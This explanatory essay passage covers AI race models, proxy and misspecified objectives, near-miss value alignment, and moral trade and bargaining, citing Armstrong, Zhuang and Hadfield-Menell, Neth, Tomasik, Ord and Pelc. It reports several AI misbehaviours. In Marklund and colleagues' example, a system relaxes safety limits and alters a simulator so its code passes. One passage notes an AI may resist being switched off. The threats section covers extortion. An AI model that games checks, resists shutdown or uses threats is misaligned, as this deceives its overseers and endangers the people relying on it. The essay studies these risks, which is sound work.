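If both capabilities are public, the better team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety is the lead divided by e, again up to 1. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

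Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, but not equally. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk approaches a third rather than zero as enmity approaches zero. The problem starts with the weakest teams, which have almost no chance of winning if they are careful and so lose almost nothing by being careless. Even slight enmity is enough to tempt them. Slightly more capable teams then cut their own precautions to stay ahead, and so on up to the most capable. If enmity were exactly zero, it would also be stable for every team to take full precautions.

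### What lowers enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. The way they scale the payoffs points to another route. They set a team's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so enmity is really a ratio:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's success) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

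Suppose a team values its own success at 10 and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0, which gives it an enmity of 1. If it comes to value a disaster at −90, its enmity falls to 10/100 = 0.1, even though it still values its rival's success at 0. In the table's setting, two such teams would take full precautions if they knew nothing about their capabilities. If both capabilities were public, the risk of disaster would be about 10 per cent, compared with 67 per cent at an enmity of 1. Rivals may therefore be able to reduce the risk by agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, even if they don't come to like each other more.

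### Whose progress helps whom

In the version with public capabilities, a trailing team can benefit when its rival improves. When enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the trailing team's payoff is 0.3. If the leader improves by 0.1, it raises its safety level to 0.8, and the trailing team's payoff rises to 0.4. If the trailing team improves by 0.1 instead, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the trailing team's payoff falls to 0.2. The trailing team's own progress helps it only if it improves enough to take a clear lead. At an enmity of 1, the leader's progress still makes a disaster less likely, but the trailing team gets 0 either way and has no reason to welcome it.

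More competitors usually make things worse. These are the chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

At μ = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the difference between the best and worst possible teams. At μ = 6, capability matters much more, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. At this value, extra teams reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. If all capabilities are public, however, extra teams make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader.

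In every case, the teams are at least as safe when they know nothing about capabilities as when they know something. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that knowing something true can leave people worse off. They don't conclude that laboratories should always keep secrets. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

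The result also concerns only information about capability. Information about precautions could help, because the teams have a common interest in being careful. With two teams, an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both could commit to full precautions, each would get 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety from 1 to 0.8 would raise its own expected payoff to 0.54 and lower the other's to 0.32. To keep such an agreement, each team would need some way to detect a cut of that size.

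## How partial agreement can fail under strong optimisation

A rival that is indifferent to how well others do can still harm them. It may share most of another party's goals and oppose none, yet leave that party worse off because both depend on the same limited resources.

Suppose a town spends 9 units of money a year on roads, clinics and parks. A wants all three, and its utility is

√roads + √clinics + √parks

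where each word stands for the amount the town spends. The square roots mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The first unit spent on parks adds 1 to A's utility, while the fourth adds only about 0.27. A does best if the town spends 3 units on each, which gives it 3 × √3, or 5.20.

B values roads and clinics exactly as A does but doesn't care about parks. If B takes over the budget, it spends 4.5 units on roads, 4.5 on clinics and nothing on parks. B's utility rises from 3.46 to 4.24, and A's falls from 5.20 to 4.24.

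When B moves the first two units out of parks, A loses only 0.20, because better roads and clinics nearly make up for the cuts. When B moves the last unit, A loses another 0.76. If A has only seen B make small changes to the budget, it may badly underestimate the harm B would do with full control.

A can avoid the loss by keeping part of the budget. If B controls 6 units and A controls 3, B pays for the roads and clinics, A pays for the parks, and A still gets 5.20. A starts to lose only when B controls more than two thirds of the budget.

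B's skill can also make up for A's loss. Suppose B controls everything but raises the total budget to T. It spends half on roads and half on clinics, so A gets 2 × √(T/2), which is more than 5.20 once T is above 13.5. B therefore has to increase the budget by more than half before A gains from the takeover. Even then, A gets only about 82 per cent of what it could get from the same money. This ratio is the cosine between their goals if we measure each good by the square root of what the town spends on it.

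### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same problem for a person, the principal, who gives an AI system an incomplete goal. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective covers only J of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. The principal wants more of every attribute, and the objective rewards more of each attribute it covers. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum; spending on parks, for example, can't go below zero.

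Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state of the world, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly without affecting its own objective, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. This means it would not have settled yet.

This proof does not require the system to have got its objective from the principal. B could also be a government or a company with its own goals, as long as it controls all the resources. That condition is more plausible for an extremely powerful AI system than for most human rivals, who usually leave each other some of the resources.

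Having an attribute at its minimum may not be very bad. For example, A loses less than 1 unit of utility when the town has no parks. But a second theorem gives two conditions under which the principal's loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least that much must be compact. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without making it either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the system eventually lowers the principal's utility to any level we name, however low.

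Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when to expect the set to be compact. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the principal's gain from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. It is enough that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, that the cost of adding more of an attribute never gets close to zero, and that each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The system then keeps increasing attributes that hardly matter any more by reducing others that matter more and more.

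Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers' utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, with all four at 5, then lowers it to 14.1 as diversity and well-being fall to zero. Its own objective rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so the designers can't tell from the objective alone when to stop. In the simulations, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the system optimised.

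### Protecting what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work in their model. The simplest is to make the system hold every attribute missing from its objective at its current level. Any gain on its own objective then also benefits the principal. If B must leave 3 units for parks, A benefits from any increase in the budget. With a budget of 10 units, A gets 5.47. Without the rule, A would benefit only if B raised the budget above 13.5.

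Another remedy is to revise the objective as the world changes. This fails against the worst possible system, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the principal's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the system doesn't waste resources, the principal can direct it to the attributes where an extra unit currently does the most good. Suppose the town starts with 1 unit for roads, 1 for clinics and 7 for parks. A should welcome B's efforts at first, because an extra unit does more good on roads or clinics than in parks. Once roads, clinics and parks get 3 units each, an extra unit does equal good on any of them, and A has to stop B. Revising the objective works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react.

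The last remedy combines the other two. At each step, the system may trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and must leave the other attributes unchanged. Repeating this leads to the best state for the principal.

The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these remedies require the same knowledge whose absence caused the problem. A designer who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would have little need for an incomplete objective. It is also hard to keep something constant without being able to measure it.

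Neth suggests the more modest rule of stopping the system when things start getting worse. The designer then needs to know only whether overall value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell, since harm may appear late or have an unrelated cause. An AI system may also resist being switched off.

If B is an independent party, A usually can't rewrite B's goals or switch it off, but A may still be able to protect the parks by law or keep enough money to pay for them.

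### When the principal ends up worse off

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. Suppose people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and value the world at x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. A system that maximises only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. The set of possible outcomes is compact in both cases, but people lose only in the first. The theorem guarantees a loss only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it cannot fall below zero.

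Compactness is also too strict, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. People can suffer from a bad objective even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the happiness example, we can squeeze all the utilities between 0 and 1 without changing which states people prefer. The system still sacrifices beauty, and people still prefer what they could have had, but the set is no longer compact. Compactness therefore can't be what makes the system harmful, since it depends on the scale we choose for utility.

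Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is best for the principal, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. A system that drives all omitted attributes to their minimum then can't reach any of these states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every available state with that attribute at its minimum is worse for the principal than today's. The system then eventually leaves the principal worse off than if it had done nothing.

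The town meets both conditions if it starts with 3 units for each good, because A can get at most 4.24 from the budget of 9 if none of it goes to parks. If parks started with more than 8 of the 9 units, only Minimal Balance would hold. B's takeover would then help A, even though it would take the town past the best split.

Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources. An incomplete objective is like a bargain that leaves some people out, whereas a fair bargain among everyone would normally give those people something. The comparison can also be literal, since an attribute might be one person's well-being. A government that cares about most of its citizens but is indifferent to the rest has an incomplete objective.

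These results describe the long run, not how quickly harm arrives. They also treat the available states as fixed. But a capable rival may enlarge the budget as well as redirect it, so A can meet Neth's condition for harm at a budget of 9 and still gain if B raises it to 14.

### Sharing every goal can be worse

It might seem that A would be safe if B cared about everything A cares about. But suppose B also wants parks, and its utility is

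1.01 × roads + clinics + parks

with no square roots. Each unit spent on roads is always worth slightly more to B than a unit spent on anything else, so B spends all 9 units on roads. A gets √9 = 3, compared with 4.24 under the B that ignores parks altogether. B would now have to raise the budget above 27, three times the original, for A to gain. The harm comes from the shape of B's preferences: A wants a balance between the goods, whereas B is willing to give up two of them for a tiny advantage.

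*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every available combination of goods in which raising any good would mean lowering another, some utility function rises with every good and ranks that combination highest. So if A knows only that B wants more of everything A wants, A can't rule out the worst of these combinations. For the town, the worst is 3. It is above zero because a B that wants more of everything spends all the money.

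The paper gives the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Even though the system cares about both, it may prefer to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

### Agreement everywhere except at the top

A goal correlation close to 1 can be misleading, as in the traveller's dilemma. A capable B picks the outcome it likes best, and that may be an outcome on which A and B disagree.

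Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, and A's utilities for them run from 1 to 1,000. B has the same utilities for 999 of them but assigns 1,001 to the outcome A likes least. The correlation between their utilities is 0.994. If B can choose any outcome, B will choose that one and A will get 1, whereas an outcome picked at random would give A 500.5 on average.

B is much more useful to A if it has fewer options. Suppose chance decides which outcomes are available, and B picks its favourite among them:

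| Number of outcomes B can choose from | Chance that they include the odd one | A's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 500.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 901 |
| 30 | 3% | 940 |
| 100 | 10% | 892 |
| 500 | 50% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

A gains as the number of outcomes B can choose from grows to about 30. Beyond that, more options only slightly improve the best outcome they agree on, while the risk of the odd outcome keeps growing. The correlation between their goals is 0.994 in every row.

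Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. The trains crash if both turn. The system can rate the other three settings exactly as people do and still rate the crash above all three. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong rating could be enough to cause a crash.

They also prove that when outcomes vary continuously, no test based on frequent agreement can rule this out. Even if a test allows only tiny disagreements on all but a very small share of outcomes, some utility function will pass it while ranking people's worst outcome highest. They construct one by adding a very thin spike to people's own utility function at that outcome.

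This proves that such functions exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues point out that the function they construct isn't natural, and that estimating the risk would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. The odd outcome in the table is just as artificial.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides evidence from less artificial cases. It studied learning programs in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the training of a language model on human feedback. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and average speed is a reasonable stand-in because, when cars drive in the usual way, higher average speeds tend to mean shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, total commuting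 time became longer than before. In the other three settings too, the stand-in matched the real goal under ordinary behaviour, but pursuing it hard produced worse results than ordinary behaviour had.

A system can also learn a nearly correct goal by watching what people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that infers she likes vegetables will serve her well at most meals, but it will keep cooking more of them when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. The paper shows that a standard method of learning from choices can make this mistake however much data it has. If people compare single steps by where each step will lead, the method learns to treat the means as ends.

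These cases also weaken the evidence A can get from B's past behaviour. A long record of agreement covers only the outcomes B could reach at the time, so it may be a poor guide to what B will choose once it has new abilities.

### Holding back

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, found a pattern like the one in the table under fairly general assumptions, and called it Goldilocks' Law. They compare a system that pursues an imperfect objective with one that has no information about the world or its designer's wishes. The uninformed system is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over. They show that even a little information about the designer's wishes can produce better results than none, provided the system doesn't optimise too hard. A system capable enough to find the best possible outcome under an imperfect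 objective can do much worse than the uninformed one.

In one example, a utility company asks a system that maintains its software to reduce power cuts and pass safety simulations. The company and the system both want fewer cuts. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensors give dangerous readings, so the system relaxes the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, and a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

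The company could forbid this once it thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to list. To make full optimisation safe, a designer would have to specify good outcomes for an enormous range of circumstances, because any particular outcome will probably be unattainable. Their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. They argue that the problem remains if a system can generalise between similar outcomes, but they prove a version of the theorem only for an extreme form of generalisation.

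One way to hold a system back, used by Laidlaw and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it visits situations much more or less often than ordinary behaviour would. They prove that this penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the real goal. The penalty can be smaller when the reward and the real goal are more closely correlated under ordinary behaviour. In their experiments, the penalised systems did better on the real goal than ordinary behaviour did.

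Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilisers*, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of always taking the best one. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, a B that picks at random from its top 100 gives A about 941 on average, even if every outcome is available. A would much prefer this B to a perfect optimiser. If B is an independent party, it has less reason to agree to choose this way, because its own average would fall from 1,001 to about 951.

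### Near misses

Like the Little-Endians, B might also care about the same thing as A and want the opposite. Suppose B thinks that the town's open spaces should be noisy racetracks. Money spent on racetracks gives B as much utility as the same money spent on parks would give A, and costs A the same amount. The table shows what A gets when B controls the whole budget of 9:

| What B wants | Parks matter as much to A as roads | Parks matter twice as much |
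|---|---|---|
| Roads, clinics and parks | 5.20 | 7.35 |
| Roads and clinics | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Roads, clinics and racetracks | 1.73 | −2.45 |
| Only things A doesn't care about | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, B also cares about racetracks twice as much as about roads. A would then be better off if B shared none of its interests and spent the whole budget on, say, a stamp collection. If B had never thought about open spaces, A would also be worse off for persuading B that they matter if B then built racetracks there instead of parks. In the middle column, A still prefers the racetrack builder to the stamp collector. As with the ten issues, B does net harm only if the opposed goal outweighs the shared ones, which here requires A to care about parks more than 1.41 times as much as about roads.

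In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls such cases near misses. His simplest example is an AI system that has a perfect description of human values but mistakenly minimises them instead of maximising them. A more accurate description would make the result worse. Marklund and colleagues similarly expect a system with a reversed objective to do far more damage than one with an unrelated objective.

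The danger also depends on how much worse things could get. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible has little to fear from a reversed goal, since there are few paperclips to lose. Someone who wants to minimise suffering has much more to fear, since there could be far more suffering than there is. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. A system that succeeds removes that millionth, while a system with the goal reversed creates a million times as much. On these numbers, giving a system this goal does more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't claim to know whether the conclusion holds once everything else is considered.

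He also doubts that near misses are worse than indifference overall. A system that tries to create happy minds and gets them slightly wrong might fill the universe with depressed ones. But it may have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, whereas an indifferent system would have no reason to avoid it if minds in pain were useful for some other purpose. The risk from near misses alone is lowest when nobody tries to give AI systems human values or when someone succeeds perfectly, and it peaks somewhere in between. Bringing AI systems' goals closer to ours can therefore increase or reduce this risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

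Near misses also happen between people. In one of Tomasik's examples, Anthony persuades Briana to care about wild animals because he wants more people to protect nature. Briana concludes that most wild animals suffer terribly and campaigns to reduce their habitats. Anthony would have preferred her to take up an unrelated hobby, such as stamp collecting. A real example is the release of captive animals as an act of mercy. Some Buddhist organisations ordered birds from dealers to free them, and hunters waited nearby to catch the birds and sell them again. Nobody would have trapped those birds for release if the buyers hadn't cared about animals. Even so, Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes.

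## Trade and compromise between parties with different goals

In most of the examples so far, B pursued its own goals and A gained or lost as a side effect. If the two can make a deal, each can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. This can benefit both even when they disagree about everything.

Suppose A and B must agree on the land tax rate and the closing time for taverns, and they want opposite things on both issues. Winning on the tax is worth 9 to A and 1 to B, while winning on the taverns is worth 1 to A and 9 to B. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. If A sets the tax and B sets the closing time, each gets 9.

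The exchange brings no gain if each issue is worth 5 to each party, because A then gets 5 from setting the tax, the same as from meeting halfway on both issues. More generally, the parties can't gain from trade when they weight the issues in the same proportions. The cosine between their goals is then −1. If one party weights the issues 9 and 1 and the other weights them 1 and 9, the cosine is only about −0.22, although they still disagree on both issues.

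### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) applies this idea to moral disagreement. He defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes many vegetarian dishes. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty, but not enough to give 1 per cent of her income for that reason alone. They agree that she will give the 1 per cent for as long as he eats no meat. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor. If Victoria gets a pay rise, her 1 per cent grows, so Paul benefits from her success.

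Even direct opponents can make such trades. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still each give $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could give the other $9,000 to his campaign.

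They can also disagree about whose campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side gets twice as much out of a dollar. Each then expects the two donations together to have the same net effect as $500 for their own side. The deal is still worth making if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

Sometimes no single option is better for both parties than working separately. Ord imagines two people who could achieve much more by working together on one project, but each slightly prefers working alone on their own project to joining the other's. Suppose each gets 4 from working alone, while a joint project gives 10 to the person whose project it is and 3 to the other. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 6.5 on average. They could also take turns, or the person whose project they choose could give money to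 the other's favourite charity.

Voters have tried moral trade. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched people in different states to swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader's national total stayed the same, so the swap did not hurt his attempt to reach the 5 per cent that would qualify him for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps are legal if they are honest and unpaid.

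In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Pelc (2025) surveyed Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign to find out how many would accept a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. Pelc first asked 2,244 people to imagine they were about to give $100 to a political cause and someone else was about to give $100 to the opposite one. When the causes were the two main parties, 86 per cent said they would agree to send both sums to a charity instead. When the causes were for and against abortion rights, 73 per cent agreed. In a second survey of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, in the last days before the election, 83 per cent accepted a similar deal between the parties.

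The money was imaginary, so these figures probably overstate how many people would go through with it. A website called Repledge tried to offer real swaps of party donations in 2012, but never carried any out. Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions stopped the site, but Pelc reports that it ran out of money after the Federal Election Commission approved it.

Some people also object to bargaining over their principles. Pelc expected reading about vote trading in Congress to make such deals seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept them. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise. They may be more willing to give way on one sacred value in return for another.

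### Compromise instead of a fight

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to winner-take-all contests. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of gaining complete control. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side.

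Suppose they agree instead to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species, because the ecologists value diversity more than numbers. If the ecologists consider the result 60 per cent as good as victory, each side is certain to get 60 per cent of what it wants, instead of an expected 50 per cent. Tomasik's figure of 60 is only illustrative, but as in the tax and tavern example, both sides gain because each gives up what matters least to it.

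The side with more power can demand more. To show how much more, Tomasik assumes that the possible compromises satisfy

ecologists' value = 100 − (welfarists' value)² / 100

and applies the Nash bargaining solution. This rule chooses the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what they could expect without a deal. Unlike the coco value, it doesn't require a common unit of utility. Doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the same deal still comes out on top.

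If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they can expect 80 points from a fight and the welfarists 20. The Nash solution gives the two sides about 88 and 34. With even chances, it gives them about 63 and 61. When the ecologists' chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the welfarists therefore lose about 27 points under a compromise, compared with 30 in a fight. The weaker side still does better by compromising than by fighting, but compromise gives it little protection against a rival's growing power.

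Tomasik also argues for helping people with other values when this requires little sacrifice, even without a formal deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) gives the example of two clubs that promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at the same university fair. Each can work on its own booth, which brings it 15 new members, or help publicise the fair, which brings each club 10. Each club counts every new member of the other club as a loss of half a member of its own, so k, as defined earlier, is 0.5.

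| | Vi helps the fair | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps the fair** | 10 for Emacs, 10 for Vi | −2.5 for Emacs, 20 for Vi |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 20 for Emacs, −2.5 for Vi | 7.5 for Emacs, 7.5 for Vi |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a club defects by working on its own booth. But the clubs will probably meet again next year, and a club that helps now may get help later. It may also gain a reputation for fairness and strengthen a habit of cooperation that benefits it elsewhere. If A could count on B to return the favor in full, A should help whenever B would gain more than A would lose, even if A has no stake in B's success. Favors are rarely returned that reliably, so the essay recommends helping only when the helper gives up little, and stopping if the other side does not cooperate.

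### How much each party needs

Whether a party should prefer a compromise to a fight depends on how much each extra share of resources is worth to it. Suppose a party can have either half of all resources for certain or an even chance of getting everything. The table shows what each choice is worth as a percentage of complete victory:

| How value grows with the party's share | Half for certain | Even chance of everything |
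|---|---|---|
| With the square root of the share | 71% | 50% |
| In proportion to the share | 50% | 50% |
| With the square of the share | 25% | 50% |

A party in the first row has diminishing returns and gains a lot by sharing. A party in the last row would rather gamble than share. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable, and who would therefore prefer a chance to turn all available matter into one brain. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare.

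Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people's values are unlikely to converge, even in the very long run, and that trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of the world they know, while a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the small group gets all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. The majority loses little because it has little use for the other galaxies.

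This doesn't work if the value each group gets grows in proportion to its resources and both want the same resources for different purposes. Each galaxy one group gains is then as great a loss to the other as the one before. The groups can still trade if they need different resources. In one of Tomasik's examples, a party that makes paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while a party that runs simulations needs stars for energy, so they can swap planets for stars.

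Parties with different goals can also use the same resources for both goals. If one party wants as many staples as possible and another wants paperclips, they may be able to fit paperclips inside the staples. Forethought calls such solutions hybrid goods. In its example, one group wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, so they could create beings that are both. But Forethought expects hybrid goods to be rare when each group wants the most value per unit of resources, because the best design for one group is unlikely to be close to the best for the other.

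Having similar interests doesn't necessarily make trade easier. Two groups that both care most about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares most about the environment. Each religious group wants the other to give up what it values most.

Greater wealth could also make deals harder. Today, a person may be satisfied with a good home, good health and some security. Someone who already has these may turn to wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. An early bargain could therefore give many parties most of what they want, but the same parties might find much less to trade once they are rich.

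### Threats

Bargaining can also leave a party worse off than if it had never met the other. Suppose A and B each control 50 units of resources, and A cares about animals while B doesn't. B can use 1 unit to mistreat animals, which A would consider as bad as losing 30 units. B threatens to do this unless A hands over 20 units.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 50 | 50 |
| A pays | 30 | 70 |
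| A refuses and B carries out the threat | 20 | 49 |

A does better by giving in than by refusing, but either way it would have been better off without B. Learning more about A's values would also help B find a more effective threat.

B would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, so A may doubt that B would do it. B therefore needs some way to bind itself in advance. Forethought expects that very advanced AI could make contracts almost unbreakable, which would help parties trust each other's promises. But the same technology could help B make its threat believable.

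A few threats could destroy most of the value of trade, because harm may be much cheaper to produce than benefits. Suppose parties spend 99 per cent of all resources on things A values and 1 per cent on carrying out threats against it. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as another unit does good, the total for A is 99 − 100 = −1. Forethought combines this danger with the effect of diminishing returns:

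| A's values | Does A get most of what it wants if nobody carries out threats? | And if threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources? |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of resources is nearly enough, and harms don't count much more than benefits | Yes | Probably |
| A small share is nearly enough, but harms count for much more | Yes | Probably not |
| Value keeps growing in proportion to resources | Only if others' plans also serve A's goals | Even less likely if harms count for much more |

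These are judgements about broad types of values, not results from a model. Forethought says that it has not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because publicising the subject could make threats more likely. Even if A always gives in to threats and nobody carries one out, A may lose most of its resources. It is unclear whether parties with very different values could agree on a legal system that reliably prevents extortion.

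### Taking instead of trading

In a 2009 Econlib post, a colleague of the economist Robin Hanson questioned Hanson's claim that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. The colleague argued that some parties may be better at conflict than at anything else, and that a single willing party can start a fight.

The tax and tavern example shows when this is a problem. Suppose B has a 95 per cent chance of imposing its will on both issues. B can then expect 9.5 from a fight and A only 0.5, so B will refuse the simple exchange, which would give it 9. But if B decides the closing time and they meet halfway on the tax, B gets 9.5 and A gets 4.5. If A concedes slightly more on the tax, both do better than they would by fighting, though A has to give up more than in the simple exchange.

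If B is certain to win a fight without any losses, it gets 10 by taking both issues, so any concession makes it worse off. A can then get something only if it has something B can't seize, such as skills it can refuse to use. A can also make B lose something by fighting. If B would lose 2 units by imposing its will, it would end up with 8, which is less than the 9 it gets from the original exchange. A party that can resist may therefore get a good deal even if it can't win.

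Two sides may fail to make a deal that would benefit both because they disagree about who would win a fight. If A thinks it has an even chance, it will demand at least 5. If B puts its own chance at 95 per cent, it will demand at least 9.5, which leaves at most 4.5 for A, so they will fight. Tomasik suggests this is one reason animals fight. Two evenly matched bull seals could divide a group of 100 cows equally and avoid injury, but they may misjudge their chances or have reason to deceive each other about their strength.

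Bargaining is simpler when neither side can take the other's goods. *Gains from trade*, an essay that imagines bargaining between very unequal civilisations, points out that if each side can go home with its own goods, both know what happens if they don't agree. If B can take A's goods instead, A starts from a much worse position. A also gains little from a trade if B can later take back what it gave. For example, B might let A set the tax this year in return for the tavern rules, then use its new income to impose its own tax next year.

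Political institutions can block trades that people would otherwise make. Forethought gives the example of a majority that bans something it cares little about but a minority values highly. The minority would have offered a lot for permission, but the vote settles the matter before the two sides can bargain. If only a few people hold power, many other values may have nobody with anything to trade on their behalf.

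### Keeping the bargain

Pelc's model shows why donors might break a deal to redirect their money. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100 to give to their own party or to a public park. Each donor gains γ for every dollar that goes to their own party, loses γ for every dollar that goes to the other party, and gains α for every dollar that goes to the park. If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the payoffs are:

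- 0 each if both give to their parties
- 100 each if both give to the park
- 150 for a donor who secretly gives to their party while the other gives to the park, and −50 for the other

So this is also a prisoner's dilemma. If γ rises to 2, a deal that both sides keep is still worth 100 to each, but cheating is worth 250. Strong partisans gain as much as anyone from a deal that both sides keep, but they have more to gain by breaking it. In Pelc's second survey, 78 per cent of strong partisans accepted the deal, compared with 88 per cent of moderates.

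People were almost equally willing to deal with a strongly committed opponent and a moderate one. Pelc had also expected that they might be keener to deal with the committed opponent, who would be giving up more. He suggests that dislike of committed opponents may have cancelled out the appeal of the bigger concession. The formula offers a simpler explanation, because a donor's payoff depends on where the opponent's money goes and not on how much the opponent cares.

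When the first survey asked people their main worry about the deal, 27 per cent of those with the party version and 23 per cent of those with the abortion version said they didn't trust the other person to keep it. This was the most common worry, though more people chose "none of the above". Ord suggests that the parties could reduce this risk by checking on each other regularly and ending the deal if one of them cheats. Alternatively, each could leave money with a third party and lose it if they break their promise.

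Trade is easier with someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong. Ord notes that a person who judges acts only by their results may think it right to break a deal once the other side has done its part, if nobody would find out. A strict rule against breaking promises can help a party reach its other goals, because others will be more willing to trade with it.

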